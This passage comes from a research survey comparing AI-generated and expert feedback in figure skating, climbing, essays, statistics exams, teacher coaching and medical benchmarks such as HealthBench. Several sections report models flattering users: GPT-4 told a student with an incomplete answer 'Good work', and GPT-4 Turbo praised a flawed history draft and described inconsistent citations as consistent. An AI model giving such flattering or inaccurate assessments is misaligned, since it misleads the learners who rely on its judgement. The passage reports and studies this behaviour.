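They praised CoachMe's skating instructions for specific details more often than GPT-4o's, but also criticized them more often for naming the wrong body part. When explaining why a CoachMe instruction was the best, they cited coordination on 12.5% of all clips, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o, and a method of correction on 21.9%, compared with 15.6%. When explaining why one was the worst, they cited a wrong body part on 17.2% of clips, compared with 9.4% for GPT-4o. They complained that the advice was too general about equally often for both, on 25.0% of clips for CoachMe and 23.4% for GPT-4o.

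The researchers went through CoachMe's bad skating instructions with the coaches and found three common problems:

- In 30.4% of them, CoachMe had mistaken the type of jump. It had first learned from a collection of everyday movements that contains no figure skating.
- In 21.7%, the instruction was correct but generic and missed the detail that most needed correction.
- In another 30.4%, CoachMe corrected something that the skater had done well.

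CoachMe makes needless corrections because every instruction in its training data suggests an improvement. It had no examples of a coach approving of a jump, so it always tried to correct something. *FormCoach* instead instructs models to answer "Keep it up!" when the user's form matches the expert's.

### Specific and actionable climbing advice

Rai and Kovashka's specificity and actionability scales do not depend on a coach's text, so a model can pick a different fault from the coach's without losing points. However, the scales do not measure whether the advice is true.

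The scales are also hard to apply consistently. Two members of the research team studied detailed definitions and examples, then independently rated 30 remarks by human experts. They skipped remarks that a scale did not apply to, so pure praise, for example, got no actionability rating. They measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and which penalizes near misses less than large differences.

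| | Remarks compared | Disagreements | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 24 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Actionability | 14 | 3 | 0.60 |

All but three disagreements were by a single point. Still, 0.28 is low for people who had helped write the definitions, and 14 remarks are too few for a precise estimate of the agreement on actionability. It seems easier to recognise an instruction that someone could carry out than to judge how precisely a remark describes a movement.

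The researchers then checked whether a model could do the rating. They counted a grade as correct if it was within half a point of the two raters' average. GPT-4o-mini was correct for 70.8% of the remarks on specificity and 85.7% on actionability, while Phi-4, a smaller open model, was correct for 37.5% and 64.2%. The test is lenient, because if one rater gave a 2 and the other a 3, the average was 2.5 and either grade from the model counted as correct.

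With these scales and several older measures, the researchers studied how to teach a model to comment on a sport for which it has no expert feedback. They first trained a video model on 18,049 expert remarks about basketball and soccer and tested it on 2,806 climbing examples. The training made its remarks less similar in meaning to the experts' climbing remarks, lowering its similarity score from 30.3 to 25.4. This was the model that commented on a shooter's hand position when a climber was removing chalk.

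They then added commentary from climbing competition broadcasts and a climbing self-coaching manual of about 98,000 tokens, both of which anyone can obtain. Similarity rose to 37.0 with the commentary alone and to 37.9 with both.

The manual had little effect on similarity. It clearly made the feedback more actionable but hardly changed its specificity. This makes sense, because a model can learn from a manual what climbers should do when they lose their balance, but the manual contains nothing about the climber in the video.

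It is unclear how much the higher actionability would help climbers. The rating prompt's examples of top-grade feedback include "Improve by adjusting foot positioning and engaging the hips more" and a recommendation for extra finger and grip exercises. Both tell the climber what to do, but they would suit a large share of climbers. A model that repeated sensible sentences from a manual would score well on actionability without diagnosing the individual climber's problems.

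### What current models see in sports video

To give good advice about a movement, a model has to recognise whether the movement was correct. Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* In one task, models saw a fitness video with a guideline such as "Keep your back straight" and had to say whether the person had followed it. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on videos where the guideline was followed and on videos where it wasn't, so guessing at random or always answering yes scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 51.7%, and the best model tested, a version of Qwen3-VL, reached 57.3%. These models can easily give such guidelines as advice, but they were only slightly better than chance at judging whether someone had followed them.

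The results were a little better for still images, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.3% and chance was 43.1%. In figure skating, the models' scores for jumps and spins correlated at most 0.28 with the competition judges' scores. The models also tended to classify a movement as correct whatever the video showed, whereas CoachMe tended to report errors. Monte e Freitas and colleagues tried cropping the picture, drawing the skeleton on it, and prompting the models to describe the movement before judging it, but none of these helped consistently.

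Newer models have the same difficulty. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamCoach*, gave three frontier models videos of basketball, soccer and bouldering and asked them to comment at the right moments, as a coach would. A model judge compared each comment with what an expert had said within two seconds of it and graded it from 0 to 5. A comment earned a 1 if it offered only a generic evaluation, and a 2 if it addressed a relevant point but was ambiguous or partly wrong. If a model made no comment near an expert's remark, it got a 0 for that remark.

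| Model | Average grade (0 to 5) | Highest possible average for well-timed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| StreamCoach | 1.49 | 2.2 |

The average grades reflect both timing and content. The last column gives a limit on the effect of timing, calculated from other figures in the study. The study also scored how similar in meaning the comments were to the experts' remarks, with at most 1 for each remark and 0 if the model made no comment near it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.33, so it must have commented near at least 33% of the remarks. If it earned all its grade points on that third, its overall average of 0.68 becomes 0.68/0.33, or about 2.0, for those remarks, and the figure is lower if it commented near more of them. Poor timing therefore cannot explain all of the low grades. Even the well-timed comments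 were, on average, no better than relevant but ambiguous or partly wrong, at least by comparison with what the expert had said.

StreamCoach, the researchers' own system, is a small model that they trained on expert comments from the same collection. Its lead also calls for some caution. After learning to imitate those comments, it scored 0.82, not far above Claude Opus 5.5. It reached 1.49 only after reinforcement learning. Part of the reward in that training came from grades by Qwen3-32B, which also graded the final test.

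The reference advice had errors too, because the researchers used language models to turn the experts' spoken remarks into short written comments. Athletes checked a tenth of the videos and found that 6.2% of the content was not supported by what the expert had said. In one case, an expert said that a soccer player's slight backward lean was a minor detail and did not need to change. The written version criticised the lean and included advice to drive forward more. The athletes corrected this, but a similar error in an unchecked video would have lowered the score of a model that rightly left the detail alone.

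Frontier models do much better on coaching questions that don't depend on watching someone move. *MoveBench* (2026) has 809 questions on sports and health coaching and scores the answers against 5,012 criteria. Claude 4.6 Opus scored highest, with 0.943 out of 1. Gemini 4 Argon, which averaged 0.38 out of 5 on the sports videos, scored 0.879. The two tests use different scales and standards, so the size of the difference means little. Many models did especially well on questions that asked them to interpret data, but their results were less consistent when they had to write a personal plan or a coaching reply. The high scores on *MoveBench* suggest that a lack of coaching knowledge is not the main reason these models do poorly on video.

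### Giving the model something to compare

If models can describe good form but cannot reliably recognise it, showing them a better player's shot for comparison might help. *CricRAG* (Singh, PB and Vatsa, 2026) tried this with cricket. Professional coaches had labelled the batter's stance, weight transfer and shot quality as good or bad in 288 short videos. For each test video, software found a similar shot by a somewhat better player and showed the model frames from both. A model judge then decided whether the feedback agreed with the coach's.

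With a comparison, agreement with the coaches rose from 67% to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 71% to 88% for GPT-4V, both now old models. According to the labels Singh and colleagues report, a program that called everything good would match the coaches about 66% of the time, mainly because they approved of the weight transfer in most of the videos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have done hardly better than that program without a comparison. Its improvement was large, but the test covered only about 58 videos and mostly shows that the model could sort good from bad, not that it could explain what was wrong.

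Another option is to measure the movement and give the model the results in words. *From 3D Pose to Prose* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fitness system that calculates joint angles, compares them with a reference movement and writes down any problem, such as a right knee at 85° when the exercise requires 90°. A language model turns these notes into feedback. When the researchers removed the notes, a model judge's grade for biomechanical correctness fell from 3.26 to 2.04 out of 5, while the timing of the feedback stayed the same.

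Part of that effect may come from vocabulary. Ji and colleagues rewrote the original coaching remarks in anatomical language, so that "lower your body more" became a target angle for the elbow. This made expert vocabulary part of the standard of correctness, and a system that receives joint angles has an advantage in matching such text. Most of that advantage disappeared on the original, colloquial remarks, where their system scored 2.56 for general accuracy and the best earlier system scored 2.45.

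One drawback of reference videos is that someone has to find a suitable one for every attempt. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) uses expert demonstrations only during training, and afterwards receives only the learner's joint positions. In tests on basketball clips, it did about as well as systems that still needed a demonstration each time. This suggests that a model can learn the standard for a good shot in advance, as long as it gets an accurate record of the player's actual shot.

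## Expert comparisons of model and human feedback on student work and teaching

A model that comments on a skater's jump must first work out from a video what the skater did. Student work is easier to judge in this respect because an essay or exam answer is already text, and researchers usually give the model the question and often the correct solution. Generic feedback on student work is therefore less likely to be due to missing facts.

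Researchers have sorted feedback on student work by what each comment does, such as praising the student, listing an omission or explaining a mistake. One large study compared models' comments with instructors' and found that the models were good at identifying what an answer left out but seldom explained what the student had misunderstood. In a 2026 study of feedback on essays, expert raters who did not know who had written the comments scored models higher than instructors on almost every quality except tone.

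### Missing content and misunderstandings

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) used 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university had given to 50 open questions on computer science. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10 and written a comment. Three low-cost models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did the same, given the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer.

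The researchers searched every comment for words typical of four functions: praise (e.g., "you cover"), remarks on missing content (e.g., "missing"), signs of a misconception (e.g., "incorrect"), and suggestions (e.g., "should"). One comment can have several functions.

| Share of comments with each function | Praise | Missing content | Misconception | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 63.7% | 77.7% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
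| DeepSeek | 83.5% | 88.5% | 7.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen | 87.1% | 60.3% | 4.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemini | 78.1% | 63.1% | 6.0% | 74.6% |

The difference in diagnosis was larger for answers that instructors had graded 0 to 2. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments on these answers, while the models did so in 5% to 7% of theirs. The models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments and suggestions in 60% to 77%. Instructors included praise in 22.6% and suggestions in 3.3%.

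Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback works mainly as a coverage checklist of the expected points a student did or did not mention. This helps a student who forgot a step in a procedure, but a student who misunderstands the procedure needs an explanation of the mistake, because adding the missing points would not correct it.

The researchers measured tone with a program that scores wording from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Instructors' comments averaged −0.07 on the weakest answers and +0.45 on the best. The models' comments averaged between +0.17 and +0.26 on the weakest answers, and between +0.37 and +0.40 overall. The models praised weak answers less often and less warmly, so Zhao and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they call the tone uniformly positive. But a student who scored 1 out of 10 would still typically read a mildly encouraging comment.

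Searching for keywords is a crude way to find comments that diagnose a mistake. It would miss "The test comes before the code, not after it", which corrects a misconception without using any of the typical words, and it would count a comment that says "incorrect" but explains nothing. The same weakness affects the instructors' figures, so it may not account for the difference. Length could account for some of it, since instructors averaged 59 words per comment and the models only 23 to 28, which leaves little room to explain a mistake.

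The models also scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, but the three scores rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Qwen's reasoning and terminology scores predict about 98% of the variation in its coverage score. A student who compared the three scores would learn little beyond the overall grade, though separate scores look like a detailed diagnosis. The overall grades were reasonable, as the models' totals correlated at about 0.8 with the instructors'.

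### Which sentences to revise first

In *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), instructors and newer models commented on the same 69 argumentative essays by twelfth-grade students, following the same instructions. Fourteen trained writing instructors wrote 696 comments, with two instructors for each essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.3 70B together wrote another 1,644.

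Most comments referred to particular sentences and to one of five goals: the writer's position, claims, evidence, counterclaims or rebuttals. Each instructor and model also ranked their three most urgent comments and wrote one comment on the essay as a whole.

Instructors and models spread their comments across the goals in similar proportions, with about 40% on claims in both groups. A model and an instructor often marked different sentences, but so did two instructors. The table gives the share of comment pairs on the same essay and goal that marked at least one sentence in common.

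| Goal | Two instructors | An instructor and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 44% | 41% | 49% |
| Claim | 17% | 23% | 27% |
| Evidence | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| Counterclaim | 36% | 51% | 66% |
| Rebuttal | 31% | 42% | 60% |

For every goal except position, an instructor's comment overlapped more often with a model's than with the other instructor's. A model that comments on a different sentence than the instructor does is therefore not necessarily giving worse feedback.

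The overlap is partly due to how much the models marked. Instructors marked 42.8% of an essay on average, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked more than 80%. A commenter who marks nearly everything will usually include the sentence an instructor chose, but the student gets less help deciding where to start.

The urgency rankings should provide that help, but they were unreliable. When two comments marked overlapping sentences and both had a rank, the ranks matched 38.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for random ranks from 1 to 3. The 38.5% includes pairs of instructors as well as models, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to get the priorities right.

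The models' comments were also longer and harder to read, averaging 87 words at a college reading level, compared with 38 words at about an eighth-grade level for instructors' comments. Instructors asked almost four times as many questions per 100 words. To give a made-up example, an instructor might ask, "What would someone who disagrees say here?" and leave the student to work out the counterclaim. Models more often tell the student what to add.

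### Errors and praise in a statistics exam

Herklotz and colleagues studied a statistics course in which 70 students took a mock exam and received 2,389 pieces of feedback from GPT-4, which had the correct solutions. The researchers found errors in 167 pieces (6.99%), 137 of which were on wrong answers. The error rate was about 11% for wrong answers, where students most needed feedback, and 2.6% for correct ones.

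Two of the 38 tasks produced 64 of the errors. In one, GPT-4 kept using a table from earlier in the exam after a new one had replaced it. In the other, it misread a variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. An instructor could have caught both problems by reading a few pieces of feedback on each task before releasing them.

The researchers also coded 276 pieces of feedback on four tasks by hand. They extended Hattie and Timperley's model of feedback into six levels:

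| Level | What the feedback does | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Tells the student whether the answer is correct | 90% |
| Response | Explains why it is correct or not | 97% |
| Concept | Explains the underlying concept | 44% |
| Process | Suggests strategies for learning | 60% |
| Self-regulation | Helps students monitor their own learning | 21% |
| Self | Praises or judges the student personally | 68% |

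GPT-4 also praised some students whose answers were incomplete. One student left out the mode when choosing measures of central tendency and still received the comment "Good work". Herklotz and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. But the platform's instructions required GPT-4 to use positive, motivating language throughout, and it is unclear from the study how much the model would have praised students without them. Students with full marks still received praise far more often than students with none.

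Students who made the same mistake did not always get the same help. Of the students who forgot the mode, one received definitions of all three measures, while another received only a note that the mode belonged on the list. The study did not compare GPT-4 with instructors, because in a course of about 300 students the usual alternative is no individual feedback.

### What a better prompt changes

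In *Beyond Correctness*, Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025) used the next year's mock exam to test ways of improving the feedback. They took 179 student answers to nine tasks and coded the feedback from five setups. In every setup, at least 93% of the feedback told students whether they were right and explained why. The other levels varied much more:

| Setup | Concept | Process | Self-regulation | Self |
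|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the platform's prompt | 3.6% | 97.7% | 33.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o with the same prompt | 22.5% | 34.0% | 0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt that lists the desired levels | 23.7% | 89.9% | 77.8% | 12.7% |
| The same, with one example of good feedback | 25.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with the example | 19.5% | 96.0% | 43.2% | 12.1% |

Switching to a newer model without changing the prompt made some results worse, partly because a length limit cut off many of GPT-4o's answers. The prompt that listed the levels did much better on self-regulation, but this result is partly circular because the researchers asked for the same elements they later counted. Feedback counted as self-regulation could also be generic. In the earlier exam, the coders had counted a reminder to check all the options carefully, which would suit any student taking any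 multiple-choice test.

Adding one example raised the share of feedback with personal praise from 12.7% to 72.9%. The example ended by encouraging the student to keep going, and GPT-4o apparently copied this. The share that explained a concept rose only from 23.7% to 25.3%. As in training, the model seems to have picked up the tone more easily than the content.

Fine-tuning cost €14.56, compared with €0.53 for the prompt that listed the levels, and brought no clear benefit. But this was not a strong test, because Ippisch and colleagues had trained the model to classify feedback rather than write it.

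### Accurate comments without examples

Lo, Wong and colleagues, in *Stretching AI’s reach*, studied feedback on longer work. At a Hong Kong university, 37 undergraduates submitted drafts of about 1,500 words on local history. GPT-4 Turbo commented on each draft under nine headings, which makes 333 comments. Its prompt contained the assignment, a description of top-level work under each heading, and an instruction to support every comment with examples from the draft. Two of the researchers checked the comments against the drafts:

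| | With an example from the draft | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 38.1% | 48.1% |
| Inaccurate | 2.7% | 11.1% |

Most comments were accurate, but more than half had no example, despite the instruction to include one. When GPT-4 Turbo supported an accurate comment with an example, 69.3% of the examples illustrated only strengths and 22.0% only weaknesses. A student might therefore see their best source quoted beside a comment that their analysis lacked depth, but no example of where it did.

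Accuracy was 86% overall but differed greatly between headings. Of the 46 inaccurate comments, 29 were about referencing. Each of the 37 drafts received one comment on referencing, so 78% of those comments were wrong, compared with about 6% under the other eight headings. In the typical error, GPT-4 Turbo described inconsistent citations as consistent, in words close to the description of top-level work in its prompt. Lo and colleagues suggest that the model used the rubric as a template for its comments.

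GPT-4 Turbo sometimes praised work that had serious problems. One student was supposed to explain the historical significance of Hong Kong's Peak Tram but wrote mostly about its capacity and construction materials. The student also visited the wrong museum for the assignment. GPT-4 Turbo praised the detailed account and the evaluation of the museum. The student's teacher noticed both problems.

GPT-4 Turbo's feedback also included at least one good suggestion that the researchers did not find in the teachers' feedback: comparing a museum's displays with best practice elsewhere. But the researchers did not code the teachers' comments systematically, so the study does not show how often teachers were inaccurate or gave no example.

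### Sound advice that misses the biggest problem

Advice can be specific and correct but still address something minor. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Help Me Write a Story* by deliberately damaging 326 short stories. They made three versions of each: one with a sentence deleted, one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one translated by a program into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The scores below are for the two strongest models and run from 0 to 1.

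| Question | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Would it fix the biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Would it repair the damage? | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Both models were better at making a sensible suggestion than at finding what most needed attention. Across all eight models, the score for repairing the damage was 0.58 for the translated stories but only 0.37 for deleted sentences and 0.38 for swapped ones. Bad translation often leaves clumsy phrases that a reader can spot one at a time, but a reader has to follow the plot to notice a missing or misplaced event.

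The researchers told the models to call a story perfect if they found no problems. GPT-4 called about a quarter of the stories perfect, and only 40% of those were intact, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

Asking directly for the one problem in the story did not help. That prompt averaged 0.44 for fixing the biggest problem, compared with 0.72 for a prompt that requested a bulleted list covering several kinds of problem. A list has more chances to include the right item, but the writer has to work out which item that is. Adding two examples of feedback lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.58, and Rashkin and colleagues noticed that models often repeated the feedback from the examples.

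These models are old, and newer ones may find more of the planted problems. The test is still useful because the researchers know which problems they planted and do not need raters to agree on the biggest one.

### One student error under different schemes

An example from Ippisch and colleagues' prompt shows how much the coding scheme matters. The task is to summarise what several companies spend on promotion, using one measure of central tendency. The correct answer is the median, 29, because one company spends far more than the others. A student chooses the mean, 58.7 million, and argues that it shows which companies need more or less money. Here are two made-up comments:

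- **Generic:** "Good effort! You cover the main idea, but your explanation lacks detail. You should review measures of central tendency."
- **Diagnostic:** "The median fits better than the mean here, because one company spends far more than the others and pulls the mean up. Sort the budgets and take the middle one. Then double the largest budget and see which of the two measures changes."

The schemes would probably code them as follows:

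| Scheme | Generic comment | Diagnostic comment |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' keywords | Praise, missing content, suggestion | Possibly nothing |
| Herklotz and colleagues' levels | Process, self | Right or wrong, response, process, self-regulation |
| Lo and colleagues' categories | Inaccurate, no example, mixed tone | Accurate, with an example, negative tone |
| Rashkin and colleagues' questions | Not specific, misses the biggest problem | Specific, fixes the biggest problem |
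| Liu and colleagues' ratings | Low for specificity | High for specificity |

The diagnostic comment contains none of the example keywords that Zhao and colleagues give, although their full list may include others. "Your answer is incorrect and you should improve it" would count as both detecting a misconception and making a suggestion. The other schemes do better because a person reads the student's answer alongside the comment. Only someone who knows about outliers can tell that the student missed the main idea and that the generic comment's praise is therefore false.

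### ChatGPT as a coach for teachers

Teachers also receive feedback, usually from a coach or administrator who has watched a lesson. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, Wang and Demszky (2023) gave transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two experienced mathematics teachers rated its comments.

Raters looked at 36 suggestions for getting students to explain their reasoning. Most were relevant, consistent with the transcript and easy to carry out, but 82% recommended something the teacher was already doing. The advice would have scored well if the raters had judged only the first three qualities. They found the problem only because they also had to judge whether each suggestion was new, which required reading the lesson.

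ChatGPT also picked out good and bad moments in the lessons. The raters found no insight in 51% of its comments on general matters such as managing behaviour, and in 71% of those on mathematical matters such as the quality of an explanation. Its scores for the lessons hardly correlated with those of trained observers on most measures. It tended to give the same score on a given measure whatever happened in the lesson.

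Wang and Demszky did not have anyone rate human coaches' suggestions in the same way, so it is unknown how often a coach recommends something a teacher already does. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### Where models score higher than instructors

The strongest evidence for models comes from Liu and colleagues, who had two college English instructors rate 105 of the essay comments from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. For comments on particular sentences, models averaged higher than instructors on specificity (3.80 to 1.96), actionability (3.61 to 2.21), and accuracy of content (4.35 to 3.71). They scored lower only on tone (3.17 to 3.35). One would expect the opposite from models that had learned an expert tone without the content.

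Length explains much of the lead. When the researchers estimated the scores for comments of equal length, the difference fell from 1.85 to 0.45 points for specificity and from 1.40 to 0.42 for actionability. The adjusted figures are not necessarily fairer, though, because a comment that identifies a weak claim, explains the weakness and proposes a revision needs more words than one that only calls the claim unclear. Those extra words may be what makes the comment useful.

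The sample was also small, with comments on only five essays, and the two raters agreed only moderately. The instructors had never met the students, and a teacher who knew the class might have written more specific comments. Even so, these ratings give little support to the claim that the models' comments were mostly empty.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores. Ten commercial models commented on computer science assignments, and the researchers scored the comments for content quality from 0 to 100. The score combines six ratings from 0 to 2, for alignment with goals, specificity, motivational tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.4, o3 99.2 and GPT-4.1 99.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lost, on average, less than a tenth of a point out of 12.

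All of these scores came from a version of GPT-4.1 that Qian and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 human-labelled pieces of feedback. Its agreement with the human labels on content quality had a kappa of 0.32, compared with an average of 0.49 for the human coders. Without fine-tuning, the models they tried as reviewers agreed with people on content quality hardly more often than chance. The fine-tuned model also scored feedback written by GPT-4.1, which may have helped GPT-4.1's result.

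The near-perfect scores suggest that strong models nearly always include the expected parts of good feedback. They are weaker evidence that the feedback addressed the most important weakness, because a comment can earn full marks for identifying a specific but less important one. The same reviewer found larger differences in factual reliability. It flagged at least one invented or contradictory statement in 19.5% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and 0.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

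Students often like feedback from models. In Herklotz and colleagues' survey, 93% of respondents called GPT-4's feedback rather or very useful, although some of it was wrong. Ippisch and colleagues cite an essay study by Gombert and colleagues (2024) in which people found feedback from a fine-tuned model more helpful than human feedback, but less motivating. Lo and colleagues interviewed six Hong Kong students, who valued the speed and coverage of GPT-4 Turbo's feedback. Five of them found some of it too general, and most preferred their teachers' comments. They may have been reluctant to say otherwise, since course teachers conducted the interviews and most of the students were talking to the teacher who had assessed their draft.

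Neither the coding nor the ratings can show whether students learn more. A 2020 meta-analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite found that feedback has a stronger effect when it addresses the nature of an error than when it only tells students whether they are correct, so a shortage of diagnoses may matter. But Liu and colleagues point out that students may skim or ignore long comments, so the length that earned the models higher ratings could make their feedback less effective. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable students different feedback and compare their later work.

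## Scoring medical and tutoring answers against expert checklists

Comments on an essay can be specific and accurate but still miss its biggest problem. A checklist that an expert writes for that essay can catch that omission. The six coaching indicators are the same for every jump, so they cannot show whether an instruction mentions the right body part. A checklist for one skater's jump could include a point for advising the skater to keep the right leg closer to the left.

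Researchers have built large tests for medical answers and tutoring in which experts write criteria for each case and decide how many points each is worth, and a model judge marks which ones an answer meets. An audit of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, used the simpler standard of whether it told patients to seek care soon enough. In some replies, ChatGPT Health identified a dangerous condition but recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

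### How HealthBench scores an answer

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health that each end with a message the model has to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Every criterion belongs to one of five axes, which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe as follows:

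| Axis | What the criteria check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right, and whether the answer signals uncertainty when the evidence is weak |
| Completeness | Whether the essential steps, risks and next actions are there |
| Context awareness | Whether the answer suits the user's role and location, and asks for missing details when necessary |
| Communication quality | Whether the answer is clear, well structured and suitably technical |
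| Instruction following | Whether the answer does what the user asked, for example in the requested format |

A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what an answer should do, and negative ones describe mistakes. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score for one conversation is

score = (points of all the criteria met, positive and negative) / (sum of all the positive points available)

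The overall score is the average across conversations. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol allows a single answer to score below 0 and requires only the final average to stay between 0 and 1. A harmful answer can therefore cancel some of the credit for a good answer in another conversation.

In Wu and colleagues' terms, this score is a weighted form of recall, with deductions for mistakes the physicians anticipated. An unnecessary scan would always lower an answer's precision, but it lowers a HealthBench score only if a physician wrote a negative criterion for it.

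In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed whose blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. DR. INFO, the medical assistant made by the researchers' company, recommended fluids and more of the missing clotting factor but did not advise calling for help.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
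| Says to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | 8 | No | 0 |

The score is −3/25, or −0.12. An opening sentence about calling for help would have changed two items and added 20 points, raising the score to 17/25, or 0.68. That is nearly three times as many points as the mention of fluids adds. If the checklist counted every item equally, the sentence would add only twice as many.

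The scoring code in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper raises every negative score to 0 before averaging, which the official protocol does not do. They report an average of 0.68 for DR. INFO on 1,000 of the hardest conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used the printed code for DR. INFO and took GPT-5's score from OpenAI, some of DR. INFO's lead may come from the difference in scoring.

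### A clear answer with a dangerous mistake

A weighted rubric can separate tone from content if the experts anticipate the mistake. Take the chatbot that told a mother with herpes to express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby. Suppose that it said so in warm, plain language and also told her, correctly, that she could keep nursing from the other breast if it had no sores. A made-up rubric might score the answer like this:

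| Axis | Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Warns against giving the baby milk from the affected breast | 10 | No | 0 |
| Accuracy | Recommends giving the baby milk from the affected breast | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Completeness | Says that she can nurse from a breast without sores | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Context awareness | Asks where the sores are | 4 | No | 0 |
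| Communication | Uses language that a new mother can follow | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Communication | Presents the steps in a clear order | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The answer earns all 8 points for communication and loses 10 for accuracy. Its total is 4 out of 28, or 14%.

If nobody had thought of the mistake, the rubric would have no negative criterion, and the same answer would earn 14 points, or 50%. It would score higher than a blunt reply that only warned against the infected milk, which would earn 10 points, or 36%, mainly because the dangerous answer communicates well. Separate scores for each axis would still reveal the problem, since the dangerous answer would get 8 out of 8 for communication and 0 out of 10 for accuracy.

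### How far to trust the judge and the points

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians and found that the model agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The percentage of matching verdicts would be a poor measure of agreement. If an answer meets 90 of 100 criteria, a judge that marks every criterion "met" will be right 90% of the time without reading the answer. HealthBench instead uses the macro F1 score, which *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The judge in this example gets 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

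This kind of agreement is about whether an answer meets a criterion. The judge takes the criterion and its points as given, so a physician's error in either would affect the score. *GAPS* (2025), a rival test, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose the points without a transparent rationale and that the criteria are not tied to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS generates rubrics from clinical guidelines.

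*ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives no partial credit to an answer that covers fewer than 10, so a model cannot raise its average with a few easy points per case. An answer can still reach that minimum while missing the most important criterion.

### Current scores

HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested it on eight models of varying strength and dropped it from its index because the scores did not separate the models well enough. It kept the successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and adjusts scores for answer length.

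The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional at its launch. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Among later models, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6, according to the software company Vellum.

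OpenAI made both HealthBench tests and uses them to track its own progress, as it explains in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. An outside evaluation is therefore helpful. *InclusionMed* breaks down the HealthBench Professional scores of the ten models that rank highest in its index by the kind of expertise each case requires. Six of the models are shown here:

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
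|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of all ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

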